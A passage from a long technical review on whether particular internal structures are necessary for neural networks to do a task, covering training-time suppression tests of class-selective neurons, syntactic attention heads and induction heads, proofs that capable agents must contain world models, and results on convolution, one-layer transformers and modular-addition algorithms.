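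Research on class-selective neurons had run into these problems. Such a neuron responds much more strongly to one class of image than to the others, and researchers often cite these neurons to explain what a network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos review ablation studies with conflicting results. Removing neurons one at a time suggested that selectivity was irrelevant or even harmful, while removing them cumulatively suggested that it helped. In another study, removing selective neurons lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, which often left overall accuracy unchanged.

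### The objection from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brains. They often call a group of neurons necessary for a behaviour if switching the group off stops the behaviour, and sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, Grace Lindsay objects that this is far from what the words mean in logic. A brainstem structure cannot be sufficient for a mouse's cries, because the mouse also needs lungs, vocal cords and the rest of its brain in a suitable state, which the experimenter usually cannot measure. A slightly different experiment may put the brain in another state and reverse the result. She would prefer researchers to model the whole process and study the conditions under which each claim holds.

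Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend biologists' use of these terms against an earlier critique. They say biologists use "necessary" and "sufficient" as shorthand for the results of removing something and adding something, and everyone understands that the rest of the organism has to be there. On this usage, a gene can be necessary in one experiment even if the process could happen without it under other conditions. This convention is reasonable, but it gives up the universal claim that the process never happens without the gene, which a counterexample could refute. Someone who reads "necessary" in the logical sense will read much more into such a result than it shows.

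Suppression tests on neural networks avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can record every part of the system and repeat the training with only the penalty changed. Compensation also becomes useful as evidence. Anderson and Sternberg warn that an animal may take days or weeks to recover from a lesion, long enough for other circuits to take over, so a lesion with no effect doesn't show that the structure normally contributes nothing. But a system that has found another way to do the task does show that the task doesn't require the structure.

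If a network fails to learn the task when a penalty keeps the structure from forming, that result still depends on the architecture, the dataset and the kind of penalty used, and the penalty may have damaged something besides its target. Lindsay's objection in The Transmitter applies fully to such a result. It applies much less to a success, because one network that learns the task without the structure is enough to show that the structure isn't necessary, though the researchers do have to show that it was really absent.

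### Penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos ran a suppression test on class-selective neurons in convolutional networks. For each unit (one filter's responses across the image), they calculated a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If a unit's activity averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else, its index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

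They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, and added the result to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \overline{SI}$$

The weight α is the only setting to adjust. A negative α penalizes selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. The final layer is left out because it has to be selective to identify the class. For each value of α, 20 networks were trained from different random starts.

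| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 20-fold | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut 5-fold | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut 10-fold | About 1% lower |

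A unit that scores 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the rest, while one that scores 0.12 responds only about 1.3 times as strongly. The networks on Tiny ImageNet were as accurate at 0.12 as before, so these networks do not need strongly selective units to reach their usual accuracy. The small losses on CIFAR-10 may mean that full accuracy requires a little selectivity, at least with this training method.

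The improvement of 2 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet is harder to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos infer that the selectivity networks normally learn can lower their accuracy. But many mild penalties improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, so a comparison with an equally strong penalty on some unrelated property would help show whether reduced selectivity caused the improvement.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%. In ResNet20, the reward also left many units permanently inactive, which could have caused the drop in accuracy. But accuracy still collapsed when the researchers used an activation function that prevents units from becoming permanently inactive. They conclude that selectivity is not sufficient for good performance either.

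Other studies suggest that the effect of such neurons depends on the setting. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) increased the number of monosemantic neurons (those that respond to a single feature of the input) in very small networks, usually without significantly harming performance. It changed the networks' starting values instead of adding a reward, so the collapse in Leavitt and Morcos's networks may have come partly from the added reward. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) suppressed monosemantic neurons during training to improve performance, and tested the method on language, images and physics simulation.

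### Was the selectivity only hidden?

A penalty on individual units could leave selectivity intact in combinations of units. Suppose unit A's activity averages 6 for cats and 5 for dogs and cars, while unit B's averages 4 for cats and 5 for dogs and cars. Their selectivity indices are only 0.09 and 0.05. But A minus B averages 2 for cats and 0 for dogs and cars, which is perfectly selective. The next layer can easily compute that difference, so the penalty would only have made the selectivity harder to see.

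Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had merely remixed the same representation. First, they compared networks using a distance measure that ignores any rotation or linear remixing of the units. If the penalty had only remixed the units, penalised networks would be about as far from ordinary networks as from each other. They were significantly further from ordinary networks at nearly every penalty strength. This shows that the penalty changed the representation by more than linear remixing, but not that the change was a loss of selectivity.

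In a second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions (weighted combinations of units) with the highest average selectivity. The highest average they found fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units too. They call this average an upper bound, but a numerical search can miss the best set of directions, so the true maximum may be higher.

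Combinations of units remained more selective than single units, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty barely changed the best selectivity the search found. This makes sense because the output layer has to tell the classes apart using weighted sums of what those layers provide. The experiment is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that individual units must be strongly selective, but it doesn't show that a network can classify images without representing the classes anywhere before its output.

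### Needed only at the start?

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn class-selective units if they do not need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they tracked the selectivity index while training ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet dataset. The selectivity index rose sharply during the first pass through the data. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

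Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) to the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Networks penalized from the beginning were significantly less accurate throughout training. Those penalized from the second pass through the training data, or from any later starting point tested, were almost as accurate as ordinary networks. The researchers conclude that the selective units in a finished network are left over from an early phase in which they were necessary.

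Ablating the finished network would not have revealed this, because in the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing units at random. Similarly, the positional encodings that Gelberg and colleagues deleted partway through training helped the model learn, but the finished model did not need them.

Another possible explanation is that a strong penalty on almost anything might disrupt learning at the start of training, because the network has not yet learned anything about the images. Two of the paper's results fit this. Strongly *rewarding* selectivity during the first four passes also made the networks much worse, and a mild penalty from the start (α = −1) made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues think the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, which would also explain both results. Testing an equally strong early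 penalty on an unrelated property would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Even if early selectivity matters, missing it does no lasting harm. Networks trained with the penalty for only the first few passes slowly recovered over 20 or more further passes. They may have gone through a selective phase later, after the penalty was removed.

Chen and colleagues found a stronger example of a structure that a network seems to need. They studied BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. During ordinary training, some of its attention heads learn to link words that are grammatically connected. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link "nests" to "builds". This structure appears abruptly, and soon afterwards the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

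To find out whether the first development makes the second possible, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on missing words} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

The sum covers every pair of words i and j that an automatic parser identifies as grammatically connected, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between them. When λ was positive throughout training, the structure did not form, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur, and the model remained worse at predicting words. The result held on average over three random starts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar.

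This is better evidence than an ablation, because the model could have learned another solution during training and did not. But the penalty may remove more than a structure, because discouraging a verb from attending to its subject also cuts the most direct route for information about the subject to reach the verb. A network that represented grammar quite differently might still need that information. The result supports the claim that this architecture needs attention between connected words, which is narrower than the claim that every learner needs such heads.

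Timing mattered too. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model than ordinary training, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Suppressing it until around step 6,000 gave the worst results. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns earlier and better when the structure is absent. Rewarding the structure throughout training helped at first but hurt later.

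### Induction heads

The largest suppression test so far concerns induction heads, a structure that many researchers have used to explain in-context learning. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a good model will continue with "Cairo".

An induction head completes a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where a model can complete "The Durs" with "leys" because the name has appeared before. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers:

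1. The first head copies into each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" now carries the information that it followed "Durs".
2. At the next "Durs", the second head looks for a token that followed "Durs" earlier. It finds "leys" and raises the probability of "leys".

The second head, the induction head, works on random sequences the model has never seen because it doesn't store particular pairs of words. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the mechanism to three adjustable numbers in a simplified two-layer transformer. Two of them each control one attention step, and the third controls the output. The mechanism formed just as well, and slightly faster, when training could change only these three numbers.

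Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including heads that match similar as well as identical tokens, may account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure jumped early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. After the jump, the models gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no jump.

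"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports an experiment that changed the architecture so that each attention head could see the previous token directly, which lets even a one-layer model form induction heads. One-layer models then showed a sudden improvement in in-context learning during training, and deeper models showed it earlier than they had without the change. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

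"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that its evidence for large models is only correlational. It suggests that the jump in in-context learning might mark the point at which a model learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. Preventing induction heads from forming during training can test whether the jump depends on them or on those other mechanisms.

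### Removing the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) first tried to suppress induction heads directly by penalising the attention pattern that defines them. In one version, the penalty worked only on the artificial sequences they had used to calculate it. In another, the pattern weakened but the model could still copy, because it had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring token. They also reset any head that began to act as an induction head, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Leavitt and Morcos checked for the same danger, that suppressing the usual sign of a structure may leave its function intact.

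They then removed the incentive instead. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves out of the loss any token that an induction head could have predicted. Position j does not count if

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some earlier position } i$$

In "Mrs Dursley saw Mr Dursley, and Mrs Dursley smiled", the second "Dursley" counts toward the training loss because "Mr Dursley" is a new pair. The third does not, because "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared. The model still receives every word as input, but training does not reward it for predicting the repeated pair.

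Researchers trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. Because excluding that many tokens could itself do harm, they trained a third model with the same number excluded at random. After 5,000 training steps, they tested how well each model could continue a random sequence on its second appearance. The ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, the random-masking model 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens HAPAX excluded rather than how many.

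The main test used 34 tasks that a model cannot solve just by copying, such as naming a country's capital or giving the past tense of a verb. Each prompt contained five solved examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the right answer excluded from the examples.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
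|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Overall, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one in the standard test and better when the correct answer was excluded from the examples. Both comparisons are biased, because repeating an answer it has just seen raises a model's score on the standard test and lowers it on the second. If a task has only two possible answers, for example, excluding the right one means that all five examples show the wrong one. The ordinary model's score for judging whether a text is positive or negative fell from 64.6% to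 2.7%, which reflects its tendency to copy more than its ability to do the task.

The fairest comparison is on word forms and translation, where excluding the answer made almost no difference. The HAPAX model did better on both, so a large loss of copying ability did not prevent this kind of in-context learning. As expected, the HAPAX model was much worse on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. It picked out the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

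These results also show that the measure Olsson and colleagues used, how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, mostly tracks copying, because so much of ordinary text repeats itself. In the ordinary model this advantage jumped as usual, while in the HAPAX model it got worse during training. But when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump and the two models did about equally well. Induction heads may well explain most in-context learning by this measure without being necessary for learning a new task from examples.

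### How much of the structure was left

HAPAX weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. Şahin and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention went to the token that an induction head should copy. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% at some point in training. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it developed gradually. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads worked against copying by lowering the probability of the token they attended to. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. The gap had been larger at step 5,000, so some copying ability probably came back.

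Some of the remaining induction may come from the starting weights. When the researchers gave an untrained network information about each token's predecessor, taken from a partly trained model, a few of its random heads attended like weak induction heads. Heads that record the previous token are probably useful for other purposes, such as joining word pieces, so a model may form them even without a reward for copying. It may be difficult to remove all induction from a transformer that can still use language.

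The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn these tasks from examples without many strong induction heads suddenly appearing, but not that it could learn them with no induction heads at all.

The main comparison also rests on one random start for each model. Two further starts, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed the same general pattern. The ordinary models had eight and nine strong heads, and the HAPAX models had one and two. In a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX scored slightly higher on the standard test, at 25.2% against 23.0%. All these models are small by current standards, and their accuracy on many of the tasks is low.

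A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that a model could predict by copying a *similar* pair, such as the same word with and without a space before it. Copying fell by 89%, and accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. The model still named capitals about as well as the ordinary one (29.1% against 29.6%) and translated words better. Şahin and colleagues attribute the overall drop to the heavier masking, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. Their random-masking control covered only the first 5,000 steps of the milder version. Training a model to the end with a random 52.5% of tokens masked would test this explanation. If that model still scored near 20%, the amount of masking would not explain the drop, and the induction that survived the milder version may have contributed to its accuracy.

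## Proofs that every successful system must contain a structure

Even the 11,000 networks in the grid-cell study were only a sample of the systems that could do the task, whereas a proof can cover every system that meets its assumptions. How much the proof establishes depends on those assumptions and on what counts as having the structure.

Most of these proofs are about world models, here meaning predictions of what each possible action would lead to. Such a model is more than the Othello networks' board, which represents only the current position.

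### What earlier proofs left open

An agent that can't see everything relevant can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each situation it might be in, given everything it has seen and done. Classical control theory shows that an agent can act optimally by choosing every action based on its belief state. This makes a belief state sufficient, but doesn't show that a successful agent has to keep one, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. For example, if the same action is best in every situation, an agent can act optimally without using a belief state.

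The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows that under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed response as a model, and people often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem proves much less than that. A controller that takes the same action in every state would also qualify, although its behaviour carries no information about the environment.

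### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a result closer to what the good regulator theorem seemed to show. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A world model is an estimate of every P with limited error.

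A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For a failure rate d, the agent's chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

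The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7. The robot has to push the door ten times, returning to it after each push. It can succeed either by having the door open at most r times or by having it open more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these. The chance of at most six openings is 35% and of at most seven is 62%, so the best robot chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7.

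Someone who has never seen the door but knows that the robot is good at such goals can infer from a switch at r = 7 that a push opens the door with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range, and similar goals for every other state and action would reveal the remaining probabilities.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

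$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

| True probability P | Failure rate d | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.007 |

When goals are a hundred times as deep, the guarantee is ten times as precise. The third row shows that even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its failure rate holds for very deep goals. In the last row, the possible error is almost seven times the probability itself, so the guarantee allows a model in which such a rare event never happens.

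For agents that care only about the next step, however, Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices put no limits on the individual probabilities. To open the door right now, the robot only has to know whether pushing works better than pulling. If pulling has a 10% chance of working, the robot will push whether pushing has a 90% chance or a 20% chance. Ranking its actions requires some knowledge of the environment, but the robot can do it without knowing how likely any outcome is.

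They also tried their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggested that good average performance might be enough, which Nayebi later proved.

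### A model that nobody consults

The proof requires only that the agent do well on the either-or goals, so a lookup table could meet its conditions. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If each combination has 50 either-or goals, the table needs about 100,000 first choices, plus 400 entries giving the next move from each state towards each destination. An agent that only looks up its next action in this table could perform perfectly on all of those goals, and anyone could recover the transition probabilities from its choices.

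Each set of 50 choices does record one probability, so in that sense the table contains a world model. But the agent never predicts anything, and it could not use what the table records to pursue a new kind of goal. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they proved that a model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent plans with it. The title of the conference version of their paper, *General agents need world models*, would describe the theorem more accurately with "contain" in place of "need".

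Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. The theorem shows that a world model is necessary in this implicit sense, but not that a system needs an organised part that it queries.

The result is also hard to compare with a probe's. A probe reads a network's activity at one moment, while this method combines the agent's answers for thousands of goals. During any one task, the network may only need to compute which of two alternatives is more likely, so a probe could find no model in that activity even though the theorem applies to the agent.

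Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and take this as a reason to build agents with explicit world models. Their theorem is a good reason not to expect an agent to become general without learning how its environment works. But it doesn't favour building the model in, because it applies equally to agents that learned without a model component. If those agents perform well enough on these goals, they have already learned the information.

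### Agents that are good at only some things

The theorem assumes one failure rate for every goal up to depth n. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so a few hard goals can make the theorem's guarantee worthless. They also prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on its goal and the current state cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% at every depth. For example, if an agent's chance of success at each sub-goal is 99% of the best possible, its chance of completing 69 sub-goals in a row is about half the best possible, and its chance of completing 460 is about 1% of it.

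This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But it makes the third row of the table less relevant, because an imperfect agent of this kind can't keep its failure rate at 0.9 as its goals become ever deeper. The new proof doesn't cover agents that also use their memory.

Lu and colleagues therefore ask for good performance only on goals that test a particular transition, and guarantee accuracy only for that transition. For d below one half, their bound is

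$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2d)} + \frac{d\,P(1-P)}{1-2d}$$

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this bound is 0.043 at depth 51, well below the original theorem's 0.105. At depth 5,001 it is 0.031, worse than the original's 0.011, because its second term does not shrink as the goals get deeper. This bound is therefore more useful for agents that are very reliable over moderate distances.

Their procedure needs the true probability of a transition to certify it. It accepts the transition only if that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, which explains why the accepted estimates are accurate. The procedure is therefore a way to audit an agent in a known environment. In a maze of 625 cells, agents reliably found a key and a door that the researchers had placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they had to find a pen and paper at uncertified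 ones. These agents planned with an explicit model estimated from samples, so the experiment can't show whether an agent built without such a model would learn one.

Lu and colleagues also proved that an observer can infer the wrong model of the environment from an agent's behaviour if there is no evidence that the agent is competent. If an agent performs badly in the real environment, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would be good. For example, a robot that always bets on a door opening would do well if the door opened easily. If the real door does not open easily, an observer who assumed that the robot was competent would infer a false model of it.

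Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out a set of intended actions, such as picking up a block, must have a partial world model. Such agents don't need a full model because they have to predict only what matters for those actions. Richens is a co-author, so this partly refines his own result.

An agent with a single purpose can manage with far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that maximise one fixed reward. With S states and A actions, there are A^S ways to assign one action to each state. Across all possible environments, each of these policies is the best one equally often, so learning which is best provides

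$$\log_2 A^S = S \log_2 A \ \text{bits}$$

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent needs a detailed model to meet the either-or goals because together they depend on every one of those probabilities, whereas an ordinary task may depend on very few.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that always respond in the same way to the same history and goal. An agent that chooses at random can avoid learning the model, but only if the required performance is low enough. If it flips a coin between the two alternatives of an either-or goal, it succeeds half the time. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper's failure rate never exceeds 50%, and its choices reveal nothing. If the allowed failure rate is below 50%, the argument works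 again, because the agent must favour the better alternative whenever one is much likelier than the other.

Proofs are harder for agents that can't see the whole state. If there is no time limit and the goals refer to the true state, even a blind agent can complete the ten pushes by moving at random for long enough. Only its first choice requires skill, and that choice depends on P, so a successful blind agent must have information about P. But it could achieve the goal without ever detecting that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing would not need any information about the environment.

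Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the theorem in another way. A POMDP is an environment whose state is partly hidden. They assume that the environment can be reset and the same history recreated, which allows repeated questions from the same starting point. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on enough goals must encode predictions of what it will observe.

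### Nayebi's bets

Nayebi covers random choices and hidden states together, and requires good performance only on average. In his tests an agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Let m be the margin, the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let w be the chance that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret d is the share of the best possible success rate that it loses:

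$$d = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.75, so the margin is 0.25. An agent that always bets on it wins 75% of the time. An agent with a regret of 0.1 wins 67.5% of the time, and the formula gives w = 0.15. So an agent with a regret of at most 0.1 makes the worse bet at most 15% of the time.

The limit is much looser when the event is close to a coin flip. At a probability of 0.55, an agent with the same regret could choose the worse bet 55% of the time. The tests must also include enough bets with clear answers. If the average regret over all tests is 0.1 and only half of them have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent could choose the worse bet in 30% of that half.

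Even perfect bets show only which outcome is more likely. The best bet is the same whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proved that one can't generally recover an agent's full predictions from such bets. To recover them, he lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches between them indicates the event's probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15.

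The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot sees a red or a green light and then travels down a corridor to a junction that always looks the same. An event at the junction has a 75% chance of happening after a red light and a 25% chance after a green one. If the robot's memory is in the same state after either light, it has to bet on the event in the same way, and on average it loses at least a third of the achievable success rate.

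This proves necessity in the full sense, because it holds for any architecture and any training method. It also explains why the memoryless agents of Govoni and Romanczuk aren't exceptions, since in their familiar arena the current view was enough to choose a good turn. But the proof shows only that the robot's internal state must differ after red and green, and one bit is enough for that. The same argument could show that the blind navigation agents need to remember something, but not that they need a floor plan.

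Nayebi also derives what he calls informational modularity. If the tests fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that each group requires. The result doesn't require these distinctions to be in separate parts of the network, so this is a much weaker property than the specialised modules that Béna and Goodman looked for.

Nayebi also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests must have matching internal states, up to a relabelling. This result assumes that neither agent keeps any distinction the tests don't require. His blog post, also called *What Capable Agents Must Know*, leaves out this condition when it summarises the result. Without the condition, one agent could remember the colour of every door it passed while another forgot them all, and no relabelling would match their memories. Nayebi says that no theorem can show that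 an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

### What leaving a structure out can cost

Some proofs show how much data or how large a network a task takes without a structure, rather than that the structure is necessary. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2021), Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora studied an artificial task in which the network receives a list of d random numbers and must determine whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A suitable convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, while a fully connected network with ordinary training needs a number that grows at least as fast as d². For an input the size of a small colour photo, with 3,072 values, d² is about 9.4 million, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant that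 multiplies d².

The fully connected network can represent the right answer, so the obstacle is learning it. When the starting weights come from a bell curve, the network treats every direction in the space of inputs alike, so gradient descent would do just as well if all the inputs were rotated in the same way, mixing their values together. The network therefore needs at least as many examples for this task as for the rotated versions, and there are so many of those that telling them apart takes about d² examples.

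The theorem doesn't apply to fully connected networks whose starting weights favor some directions over others, such as the networks that Bencomo and colleagues gave meta-learned starting weights. The proof concerns learning from an unbiased start with limited data, where convolution (or some other source of the same bias) can be necessary in practice.

Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to complete a repeated sequence. Their proof converts the transformer into a method for sending messages.

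Suppose Alice has N secret bits, and Bob wants to know one of them without telling her which. They write a text together. Alice supplies the bits, and Bob puts a star before the one he wants and a blank before each of the others. The text ends with another star. The induction task is to give the token that followed the earlier star, which is the bit Bob wants.

A one-layer transformer computes its output at the final star from weighted sums over the rest of the text. Alice can work out her bits' contribution to those sums without knowing where Bob put his star. She sends it to Bob, who adds the contribution of his own symbols and computes the transformer's answer. Since Bob might need any of her bits, her message has to carry enough information for all N. With h attention heads, each producing m numbers with p binary digits, the message has roughly hmp bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion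 to N.

A two-layer transformer can use an induction head, so its size needs to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of N. The proof fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that ordinary one-layer models form no induction heads. It also fits their exception, the one-layer models whose heads had direct access to the previous token. In those models, the contribution of Alice's bits would depend on Bob's symbols, so she could not calculate it alone.

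The theorem rules out small one-layer transformers, but it doesn't establish how a deeper network must work, so it doesn't show that a two-layer transformer has to use an induction head.

### One task, several algorithms

Networks can solve the same task in different ways, and modular addition is the best-studied example. Yildirim's networks placed the numbers around circles and added them as angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can change the method it learns.

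Take addition on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 3 and 5, the "clock" method adds the angles, 90 and 150 degrees, to get 240 degrees, which is 8. It does this by multiplying waves, using identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The "pizza" method averages the two points on the circle instead. For angles α and β, the midpoint is

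$$\cos\left(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right) \cdot \left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies inside the circle at 120 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 240 degrees again. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

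A network whose attention weights are fixed and equal can only average its inputs at that stage, which suits the pizza method. Some networks ran several methods in parallel, and others used more complicated ones. So adding the angles as the clock method does isn't necessary for this task. Both methods use the circles, which is consistent with the circles being necessary but doesn't prove it.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer in its own way, and together the groups leave one candidate. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure.

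A claim of necessity can therefore be false for a detailed description of a structure but true for a more abstract one. Even the abstract procedure isn't necessary for addition. For addition modulo 113, a network with one hidden unit for each of the 12,769 possible pairs could store every answer and never make a mistake. It would have no circles and nothing like the remainder theorem. The task rules out such a network only if it requires correct answers for pairs missing from the training data.
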